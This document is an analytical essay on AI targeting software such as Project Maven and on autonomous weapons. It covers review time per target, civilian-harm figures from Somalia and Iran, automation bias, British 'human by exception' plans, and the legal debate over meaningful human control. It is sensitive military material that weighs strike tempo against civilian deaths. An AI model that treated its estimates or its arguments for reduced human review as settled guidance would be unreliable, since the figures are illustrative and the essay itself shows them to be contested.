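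Twenty seconds is long enough to recognise a man's voice in a recording but not to find out whether he is a fighter. If the officers' account is right, the software identified people as fighters, and the human reviewers checked only whether the target was a man, which is much easier. The account comes from anonymous sources and covers one army early in one war, so it isn't evidence of how long American reviewers take.

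Tollast and colleagues report that scholars disagree about what is responsible for the harm in Gaza. Some attribute it to the Israeli military's tolerance for civilian deaths, which they think would have shaped the use of any tool. Others argue that AI targeting systems carry risks of their own. The 20-second check gives some support to both views, because commanders chose to accept it, but a force without software that could produce thousands of names would have had much less use for so short a check.

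### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's productivity comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many consider the most efficient in American history. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one.

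Probasco studied how the Army developed the software and did not test how well it worked. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Her account doesn't define "performance" or give error rates for either cell. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, so nobody had to check whether civilians had returned to a target. The figure of 20 also seems to leave out the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the people elsewhere who trained the models. The software probably does greatly reduce the staff needed, but a ratio of one to a hundred overstates the reduction.

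The exercises also produced some evidence that people can distrust the software when they should. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and asked the developers to improve it, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. (The first models, by contrast, could be right less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain, but those scores are years old and don't describe the current ones.)

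The war against Iran provided the first figures from a large campaign. CSIS reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. Tollast and colleagues describe the tempo as the highest sustained rate since the invasion of Iraq in 2003, which suggests that a force without Maven had managed something comparable. The number of aircraft, missiles and tankers also limits how many targets a force can strike, and better software doesn't increase that number.

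### How long could somebody look at each target?

A simple formula gives the time available for each review:

Minutes per review = (reviewers × hours worked × 60) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

Suppose 20 reviewers, the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell, each spend ten hours a day only checking targets, with one reviewer per target. Together they have 12,000 minutes a day.

| Tempo | Targets | Time per target |
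|---|---|---|
| Average over 38 days in Iran | 340 a day | 35 minutes |
| First day in Iran | 1,000 a day | 12 minutes |
| One European general's wish, reported by Tollast and colleagues | 3,000 a day | 4 minutes |
| The 18th Airborne Corps' goal | 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds |

If two people have to check each target separately, the time available for each check halves. It halves again if the reviewers reject half the targets, because the team then has to check twice as many candidates as the force strikes. Stricter reviewers therefore have less time per target, unless the commander accepts fewer strikes.

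The real size of the American review teams isn't public, so the table can't show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. If there were 200 reviewers, they would have had two hours for each target on the first day.

### Why tempo does not reveal review time

A force can also strike in a day targets that it spent years preparing. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Central Command maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. If analysts had spent two hours on each of the first day's 1,000 targets at some point in the previous ten years, the work would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a year for one person. But they could also have spent five minutes on each, and the number of strikes doesn't show which is true.

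Former military leaders told Albergotti that people also review planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images for changes. The former leaders were describing normal practice, not what staff did in February, and later reports said that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The order of these steps is also a weakness, because the software that is best at detecting a new wall is used only after a person has become suspicious.

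Strike counts are a better guide to how much review each target gets once a force has used up its prepared targets, but only if the number of new targets is also known. Suppose the team of 20 has 340 targets to check in a day, 290 from the old list and 50 from the last few days. If rechecking an old target takes ten minutes, the team has about three hours for each new one. If all 340 are new, it has 35 minutes for each. The public figures for Iran don't separate old targets from new ones.

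An early review also loses value when the target changes, as the strike at Minab showed. Outsiders could better judge how carefully a force reviews its targets from the date of the last human check than from the number of strikes.

### Did Maven affect civilian harm in Somalia?

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of US strikes in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, is the only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven. Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years on either side of that date. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

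| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, but this rise is small enough that it could be due to chance.

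The US also loosened its rules for strikes at about the same time. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes began nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some of their effect. Comparing strikes before and after March 2017 would be a useful check.

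The Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used Maven, so nobody can separate the software's effect from the other causes. If the software had reduced deaths per strike by 20% while the looser rules raised them by 65%, the combined effect would be 0.8 × 1.65 = 1.32, almost exactly the increase in the table. Shabibi is right that the figures provide no evidence that AI reduced harm, and the article acknowledges the other factors, but the figures are too crude to show a moderate benefit even if there was one. They do support a narrower worry. Maven was meant to help find more targets, and more strikes at the same error rate kill more civilians.

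During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, for example, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The commander made the decision, but might not have considered the vehicle at all without Maven's detection. A man named Barakat, who was being driven home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project.

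### Freed for harder judgments, or left approving lists?

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, makes the best case for the software. According to CSIS, he told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour day, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the time spent gathering data, analysts would have more than five hours. They could use that time to look for a clinic behind a depot, or for evidence that a suspected launcher is a tanker.

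Whether they get to do so depends on how commanders use the saved time. If commanders ask for 17 times as many targets, each target still gets the same few minutes. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it gives is about speed and staff numbers. Most of the goals officers have stated in public are also numbers of targets or decisions, and none is a minimum time for reviewing each one.

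The opposing worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily and overlook signs that it is wrong. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, warned that approval could become "a mere formality". Even Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review", according to Albergotti.

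Accurate software can strengthen reviewers' bias toward accepting its suggestions. If 5% of the suggestions are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and rarely learns of the errors, because damage assessment may not reveal them. Among 1,000 suggestions, 50 would be wrong. Reviewers who examine each one afresh and catch 80% of the mistakes would let 10 through, while reviewers who have come to trust the system and catch 30% would let 35 through. A command could test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to the list and counting how many they catch.

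Some proposals would deliberately reduce human checks on the software. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff at the US Army War College, addresses the queue that forms when software detects targets faster than analysts can inspect them. It proposes a controller, a program that weighs the software's confidence in a detection against the commander's tolerance for risk. High-confidence detections would skip the analysts, but a person would always make the final decision to fire.

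For example, ten analysts who need two minutes for each of 2,000 detections would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the controller let 80% of the detections skip inspection, the analysts would finish the rest in 80 minutes. But if 2% of those 1,600 were wrong, 32 mistakes would reach the last officer without an analyst's review. Lowrance and colleagues treat that officer as the safeguard that makes the shortcut acceptable, but the officer may well assume that the earlier steps have already dealt with identification. Lowrance and colleagues also acknowledge that these models make mistakes when a scene doesn't resemble their training data. The confidence score comes from the same model, so it may be high in those same cases.

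### Britain's "human by exception"

Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to connect satellites, drones, soldiers and other sensors to weapons across the forces. Tollast and colleagues studied the plans through interviews and conversations with officials, service members and companies. They found slides from a March 2026 industry day in which the Ministry of Defence's targeting organisation listed "automation by default, human by exception" among its principles. Four technology and defence companies, including Thales and Leonardo, supported the study financially.

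British policy elsewhere promises "context-appropriate human involvement", which could be compatible with this principle. Nobody needs to approve each transfer of coordinates from one program to another. Applying the principle to target identification is a problem, however, because a person or software then has to decide which targets are exceptions. If software decides, it will flag cases that look doubtful. A school that the database lists as part of a naval base doesn't look doubtful, so it would go through without human review.

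Another principle on the slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards inherently slow a process down. That is a little too strong, since some safeguards prepared in advance also save time. An up-to-date no-strike list, for example, protects a clinic and saves the staff from searching for it during a strike. But their objection holds for any check on a particular target, which takes time and is useful only if it can stop the strike.

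Some of the practitioners consulted doubted that such rigorous safeguards were necessary, arguing that Britain's enemies don't feel bound by them and that delay is dangerous. Delay can cost lives, as when a launcher fires before anyone approves a strike on it. That is a reason to prepare checks in advance and have enough people to make them, but a poor reason to drop them, because bombing a misidentified building is no more useful against an enemy that ignores such safeguards.

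According to the study, authority would also move down the ranks. British ministers and senior officials became used to following sensitive strikes closely during the counter-terrorism campaigns, when there might be one planned operation every few weeks. They couldn't follow hundreds of strikes a day that closely, so mid-level or even junior commanders would have to approve most of them. Those commanders would work from lists they had not helped make, and the less time they had, the more they would depend on the software's ranking and labels.

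The Digital Targeting Web is still at an early stage, and Tollast and colleagues found that its future users disagree about how their jobs will change. Tollast's team also doubts that it can multiply the number of targets as much as its supporters hope. Radio signals can reveal hundreds of possible targets, but an enemy can fake the signals, and near towns the staff would usually need a camera to confirm what is there. With too few cameras, targets would wait for confirmation however quickly the software had found them.

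## Which decisions does an autonomous weapon take over?

Maven proposes targets, and a person orders any strike. In an autonomous weapon, similar software controls a warhead. How much a person still decides depends on whether, before launch, they chose one object, a group of objects or only an area to search.

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon may still be operator-supervised, meaning that someone can watch it and stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is.

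### Three kinds of weapon autonomy

| Step | Steers itself to a chosen target | Picks within a chosen group | Searches an area for a class of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | A person | A person finds the group | The weapon |
| Fix | A person | A person identifies the group; the weapon locates its members | The weapon compares sensor readings with a description |
| Track | The weapon, after launch | The weapon | The weapon |
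| Target | A person approves the object | A person approves the group; the weapon picks the member | A person approves a class, an area and a period; the weapon picks the object |
| Engage | The weapon steers; a person may be able to stop it | The same | The same |
| Assess | People, using other sensors | The same | The same, if they know where to look |

A weapon that only steers itself leaves the choice of target with the operator, but the operator can lose the final decision of whether to call off the attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. If a bus pulls up beside the target after the link fails, nobody can turn the munition away. Staff therefore have to decide before launch what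 the munition should do if it loses contact or loses the target, such as dive into an empty field.

When a weapon selects a target from within a group, no person decides which member it hits. People instead define the group and any order of priority in the weapon's settings. The person who approves "that formation of tanks" must first judge every vehicle in it, including any armoured ambulance driving with the tanks.

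Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade detects a tank formation and launches drones at it 20 minutes later, after the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could by then be 10 kilometres away in any direction, so the drones would have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres, almost the size of the invented kill box over the valley. The drones might still count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the formation, but in practice they would be looking for any tank in the area. The directive doesn't make clear whether that is allowed.

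With a searching weapon, no person identifies or chooses the individual target. Instead, people set a search area, a time limit and a target profile, which describes what the weapon may attack in terms its sensors can measure. Israel's Harpy has attacked radars in roughly this way since the early 1990s. Radars transmit distinctive signals, so they are unusually easy to describe compared with targets such as a lorry carrying a missile.

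### The launcher without a crew

In the crewed version of the launcher example, the bomb landed just before the enemy could fire and drive away. Suppose staff instead launch a searching munition at midnight, programmed to circle over the likely launch areas until 4.00 and attack any loaded launcher outside a town. At 1.40 the long vehicle stops in the field near the farmhouse.

| Judgment in the crewed strike | Where it sits now | What changes |
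|---|---|---|
| Are loaded launchers worth an immediate attack? | Target profile | Little; the commander had already decided this |
| Where should the search take place? | Area limit | Staff can't move the search without a radio link |
| How much evidence is enough? | Target profile | "Two kinds of evidence" becomes a required match in shape and radio signal |
| Is this vehicle a loaded launcher? | Nowhere | Software compares it with the profile, and no person looks |
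| Do the intelligence agencies agree? | Nowhere, for this vehicle | They now have time to check the profile |
| How does it rank against other targets? | Target profile | The munition can't respond to a target that nobody listed |
| Which aircraft should go? | Decision to launch | The depot mission goes ahead |
| Which warhead and fuze suit the target? | Choice of munition | Weaponeers can choose for a launcher, not a roof |
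| How many civilians might the strike harm? | Area and time limits | The old estimate remains, but nobody looks for people on the video |
| Would it be lawful and within the rules? | Profile, area and time limits | A lawyer reviews a kind of attack, not this attack |
| Should the strike go ahead? | Decision to launch | The approving officer doesn't know which vehicle it will hit, or whether there will be one |
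| Is it still the same vehicle? | Nowhere | Software tracks it |

Some of these changes, such as the better choice of warhead, are improvements, but the fuel tanker is a difficult case. In the crewed version, analysts had three minutes to notice that the radio signal was coming from a launcher half a kilometre away. The munition will hit the tanker unless somebody has required the shape and the signal to come from the same spot. If somebody has, the software will apply that check every time, which tired analysts may not, but it will apply only the checks that people thought of before midnight.

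Speed is a weaker reason for leaving people out than it seems. A munition 5 kilometres away, flying at 150 kilometres an hour, reaches the field in two minutes. With the original three minutes for identification and five for checks and approval, the strike takes ten minutes, while the launcher stays for twelve. The same steps took fourteen minutes in sequence when an aircraft had to fly in. A munition already overhead therefore leaves time for all the human checks, provided the radio link works. The enemy may jam that link, which is a better argument for full autonomy in this case than speed.

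### When civilians arrive after launch

Suppose staff looked at the farmhouse just before midnight and found it empty. At one o'clock a family comes home and goes to bed, and forty minutes later the launcher stops outside. The vehicle fits the profile and is within the area and time limit, so the munition attacks.

Proportionality depends on the harm the commander expects. At midnight the commander had reason to expect little, so the launch may well have been lawful. In a crewed strike, somebody weighs the expected harm again when approving the attack, and the crew can still refuse. The duty to call off an attack once the harm would clearly be excessive does not protect people at the farmhouse if nobody is watching the farmhouse and nobody can contact the munition.

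The crewed strike might have killed the sleeping family too, but a drone operator watching at one o'clock could have seen their car arrive.

A time limit can partly make up for the missing check. Suppose that people return to farms like this one at random, once every 20 hours on average. The chance that somebody returns within t hours of the last look is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/20)

It is about 5% after one hour and 18% after four. A commander who would accept 5% but not 18% could limit each flight to an hour and have staff look again before launching the next munition. Choosing the limit is a kind of proportionality judgment, but it concerns the average farm rather than the farm where the launcher stopped.

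Designers could also program the munition not to attack if its camera detects people within 100 metres. This would protect a family standing in the yard but not one indoors, and it would also prevent an attack on any launcher whose crew was outside. The military advantage can also change. If the launcher fires a minute before the munition arrives, destroying the empty vehicle may no longer justify the risk to the farmhouse.

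Directive 3000.09 addresses part of this problem by requiring weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or ask an operator. The family's return doesn't violate the time or area limit. It would stop the attack only if someone had included a constraint that the farmhouse be empty and the munition could detect that it no longer was.

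### What American policy requires

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often said it does. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A note by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this standard doesn't require a person in the loop. Somebody must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The munition over the farmhouse could meet that standard. American officials have called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting.

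The directive is more specific about who must approve a type of weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service, and must now notify Congress of any waiver. None of these officials would consider whether to send a munition over a particular area at a particular time.

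The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 edition remains the best guide, though the Pentagon may have issued a new one. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A munition beyond radio contact would have trouble meeting that requirement.

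A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished the same month would go further. It would require human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would have the Pentagon's testing office check these weapons under realistic conditions, while the proposed Pentagon budget would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. It isn't clear whether the final law will include these provisions.

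In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials said that AI weapons projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The directive may also be too narrow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read it as a rule about drones and munitions, when the decision to strike may come from the software that commands them. Suppose such software selected the launcher as a target and sent a munition that could only steer itself. The munition alone would look semi-autonomous, yet no person would have selected the target. The directive arguably covers this case already, because it requires an operator to select the target, but an explicit rule would be clearer.

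### Britain and NATO

Britain and NATO use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes a British defence ministry publication of November 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight". In its broader policy, the ministry promises "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for AI, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

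The British wording seems stricter than the American, because oversight and control suggest that someone can intervene after launch, while the American requirement for judgment can be met before it. But "context-appropriate" would let officials conclude that nobody needs to watch a one-hour search over an empty field. NATO's principle mostly concerns who answers for the result. None of these phrases requires a person to approve each target.

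Some governments want a stricter rule. At talks in Geneva in March 2026, several pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Delegations remained sharply divided.

### What has happened in Ukraine

Most of the documented autonomy in Ukraine helps a drone navigate or recognise a target. CSIS describes both functions as routine there. They matter because jamming, distance or terrain can cut the link to the pilot, and most drones are useless without that link.

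In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the signal and use its camera software to identify and prioritise targets. If this account is right, the drones took over some of the steering and some of the choice of targets within a group.

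Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, is the main weapon claimed to search for its own targets. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025, that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS, writing after June 2026, is inconsistent. It first says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

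Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but it can also examine the wreckage. Its analysts may find a camera, a processor and recognition software, but they are much less likely to learn whether a person had picked the target before launch. The evidence that Russia has a drone built to attack by itself is therefore stronger than any evidence of how often it has done so. Neither account gives a number of autonomous strikes or an error rate.

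A similar dispute followed the war in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone there. Its maker, STM, rejected that description and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes.

### Who keeps the final decision human?

Drone units on both sides in Ukraine usually have a person decide whether to engage. CSIS describes a typical mission with one small attack drone as needing three to six people, including a commander who makes that decision. It doesn't give the units' reasons, and it treats the large crew as a problem for software to solve. The practice may therefore be due more to the limits of current drones than to principle, in which case it could change quickly.

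The American company Anduril says its Altius drones can work in teams under one operator. The drones can carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. Just Security attributes such restraint partly to technical risks, including hacking, unintended attacks and unexpected interactions with the surroundings. The directive gives makers another reason for restraint, because adding an autonomous mode subjects a weapon to senior review even if it can also operate without that mode.

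In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software could have helped by pointing out contradictions, but that a person must decide in close combat on the ground, where soldiers have to infer what someone intends. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

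Ramos's own case is awkward evidence for his argument, because a person with good information made the mistake. The American government argued in a 2018 paper that automated identification and engagement could make strikes on military targets more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That is plausible for a radar or a warship. Ramos has the better argument when the system must judge whether a person in a window is hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, because there may be no measurable feature that separates the two.

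### Does autonomy remove a phase?

When a force uses a weapon that searches for its own targets, all six phases of the targeting cycle remain, but phase 5 may involve no human judgment after launch. People can make general judgments in the earlier phases without much difficulty, such as whether launchers are worth attacking and what evidence identifies one. They can't judge circumstances that arise later, such as a family arriving near a launcher an hour after the weapon is launched, so they have to rely on a forecast.

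The work done in the earlier phases would have to change because a target profile, unlike a target folder, doesn't specify a location. Intelligence agencies would need to identify what else in the region the munition's sensors could mistake for a launcher, and the people estimating civilian harm would have to consider every farm in the search area.

Assessment becomes harder too. A munition that explodes destroys its own camera and any untransmitted record of how it selected its target. If jamming cut the link, staff may not know that it attacked anything until somebody finds the wreck. They would then have to work out from the wreck whether the software had mistaken a fuel tanker for a launcher.

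## Is human judgment earlier in the cycle enough?

People make all their judgments about a searching munition's attack before they launch it. How much this differs from a crewed strike depends on how much the crew decides. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who consulted more than fifty military practitioners, argues that people exercise control throughout the six phases of targeting, and that the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on the moment of firing. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work, and much of that happens before a pilot takes off.

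### A bomb dropped through cloud

Ekelhof's main example comes from *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes posts without adopting their views. She describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

The pilot starts with a briefing. The target package describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended bombs and an estimate of collateral damage, which is low if the pilot follows the planners' restrictions. The forecast is for thick cloud and heavy rain at night. Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have already vetted, validated and approved the target.

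| Step | What the pilot does | What the pilot relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to where the bomb can reach the compound | Coordinates from the planners |
| Fix | Usually makes no visual check | The earlier validation, the aircraft's systems and the bomb's guidance |
| Track | Almost nothing, since the compound can't move | The same |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the bomb's course, angle and speed at impact | The planners' legal review and damage estimate |
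| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer that suggests the best moment |
| Assess | Reports a hit, if that much is visible | Other sensors, later |

Since the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may well have permission to release the bomb without calling for approval. The pilot can still refuse to press the switch, for example if the equipment fails or a radio message cancels the mission, but probably won't see anything through the cloud that would justify refusing. After release, the bomb flies to its coordinates. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or works out whether the attack is lawful. Pilots on dynamic missions may know even less, and sometimes don't know what type of target they are attacking.

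Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but people disagree about whether this pilot exercises it. Article 36, a British campaign group, holds that someone who presses a fire button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" when a computer indicates does not really control anything. Others argue that the pilot does have such control, because he or she releases a familiar weapon at a known target and expects a particular effect. Ekelhof thinks both sides are asking about the wrong person, and prefers to ask whether the military organisation controls its targeting decisions, which she calls "distributed control". In a later journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

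If the pilot in Ekelhof's example bombed the invented depot, the clinic next door would be protected only by the aimpoint, the fuze and the rule against daytime attacks, all of which other people had chosen. A second person in the cockpit would not add any protection. Ekelhof built the example mostly from interviews, so it doesn't show how common such strikes are, but it is enough to refute the assumption that a pilot who bombs a target must be looking at it.

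But not all supporters of meaningful human control make that assumption. In a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one early writer on the idea says that the original version never required physical control of the weapon, and that control includes the processes and doctrine around it.

### One decision or many?

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, also argues that planning keeps people in control. He points out that no rule of war requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians by itself, as long as the people who use it have good reason to expect lawful effects. Ekelhof sees many decisions, but Roorda singles out a "central decision", made at the last point when anyone can influence the violence that follows. That point comes at launch for a weapon that searches for tanks, but for a cruise missile that staff can redirect in flight, it comes when redirecting it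 is no longer feasible.

According to Roorda, the person who makes this decision needs to know the current situation, how the weapon will behave, what could change before it takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. Anyone who still has doubts should postpone or cancel the attack. A commander might therefore give a more sophisticated weapon less freedom if they can't predict its behaviour.

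Roorda's test is awkward for the F-16 case. The last chance to prevent the explosion is at release, so the pilot makes the central decision. The pilot knows the bomb and the orders, and little can change in the 35 seconds or so that the bomb takes to fall from 6,000 metres (ignoring air resistance). But the pilot doesn't know what is happening at the compound or how good the intelligence is, and has to trust the planners about both.

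The time since the planners' last look at the compound therefore matters more than those 35 seconds. Suppose they found at eight in the evening that a house beside it was empty, and the bomb falls at two in the morning. If people come home at the same rate as in the farmhouse example, once every 20 hours on average, the chance that somebody has returned is 1 − e^(−6/20), or 26%. The crewed strike is worse in this one respect, since the chance was only 5% for a searching munition that staff launched straight after a check and limited to one hour.

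### Must somebody judge each attack?

In its position paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the ICRC calls for a human-centred approach to military AI. It holds that the law requires people to judge each attack in its particular circumstances, so good general preparation isn't enough. The wording of the law supports this, because it refers to the circumstances of the moment and the harm expected from an attack, and a rule written the week before may not reflect either.

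An individual attack can also be disproportionate even when the average prediction is accurate. Suppose a commander permits strikes on launchers because each should kill one civilian on average. Nine strikes kill no civilians, and a tenth hits a launcher beside a crowded farmhouse and kills ten. The average is as predicted, but the tenth attack may have been disproportionate. Only someone who considered that particular launcher and farmhouse could have recognized this beforehand.

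Article 36 put this concern at the centre of the debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the group argued for making meaningful human control over individual attacks a legal requirement. *What is meaningful human control anyway*, a commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute, accepts part of the argument but is sceptical of that standard, objecting that the law of war already requires attackers to obtain information about the place, the target and the weapon's effects.

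Roorda describes the rules as result oriented, which seems only partly right, because attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target. An attacker who bombs a building without checking it and happens to hit a command post has achieved a lawful result but neglected that duty.

The ICRC's objection weakens Ekelhof's argument more for some weapons than for others. In the F-16 case, planners judged one particular compound, so a critic could object only that they did it too early or relied on poor information. With the searching munition, nobody has judged the particular vehicle. The F-16 case therefore shows that the person who releases a weapon doesn't need to see the target, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to have identified it.

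Whether earlier judgment is enough also depends on what counts as one "attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, with no limit on area or duration. Staff who launch twenty munitions over a province and call this one attack could use a single legal review to cover twenty explosions in places that nobody has examined. If each explosion is a separate attack, none has been reviewed individually.

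### What if software weakens the earlier judgments?

Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar, questions whether people in the earlier phases still exercise the judgment that Ekelhof and Roorda rely on. She warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that decision-support software can produce target lists so long that staff under time pressure skip validation. A commander may also "anchor" on the software's first casualty estimate and adjust it too little when new information arrives. For example, if the first estimate for the clinic is 2 and a later report suggests 6, the commander might settle on 3. Officers who routinely accept such recommendations may gradually lose the ability to make the assessment themselves.

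If Dorsey is right, distributed control could fail without anyone noticing. Other people have validated the compound, so the F-16 pilot does not check it. If they approved it only because it was on the software's list, the pilot's trust is misplaced and no later step is likely to reveal the problem.

Ekelhof anticipated much of this in 2018, when she warned that software that determines what analysts see could influence target selection even more than an autonomous weapon does, and that each decision limits the choices of people later in the process. She thought a loss of control was possible but not inevitable, and that better information might even increase control. Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help protect civilians. They disagree more about how much reassurance the process offers than about how it works.

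Dorsey argues mainly from known psychological biases and reports about recent wars, so the size of the effect on commanders is uncertain. A command could measure anchoring fairly easily by giving two groups of officers the same target folder, showing one group a software estimate of 2 casualties and the other an estimate of 12, and then giving both the same new intelligence. If the second group's final estimates stayed much higher than the first group's, the software's number would be influencing a judgment that officers are supposed to make themselves.

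Dorsey's later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), stresses that attackers must take precautions before and during any proportionality assessment. A commander who sees a low estimate might approve the strike immediately, even though waiting two hours for the clinic to empty would have been feasible and safer.

### Who answers for a decision that many people made?

Spreading control across many people can also leave nobody responsible for the result. If the pilot bombs the depot after a food charity has moved into the repair hall, everyone from the folder's author to the pilot could say they acted reasonably on the information they had, because each relied on somebody else's account of the hall.

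Ekelhof concedes that autonomous technology could shift responsibility towards senior officers or developers, or leave a gap in accountability. Roorda replies that such gaps are not unique to these weapons and that criminal law and greater transparency should deal with them. He is right that the problem is older than the technology, but his argument relies on the planning process, where responsibility is already hard to locate.

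Astrid Nordin and Dan Öberg go further, arguing that the targeting process has itself become the agent and that the people in it disappear as agents. In *A choking(?) engine of war*, Danielsson and Ljungkvist (2022) respond that if human agency is hard to find, researchers should look harder for it. They use the philosopher Theodore Schatzki's idea of a "practice", a set of actions organised by skills, explicit rules, shared goals and wider beliefs. On this view, what people do determines what following the rules amounts to, rather than the rules determining what people do. Their agency lies in the actions that maintain or change the practice.

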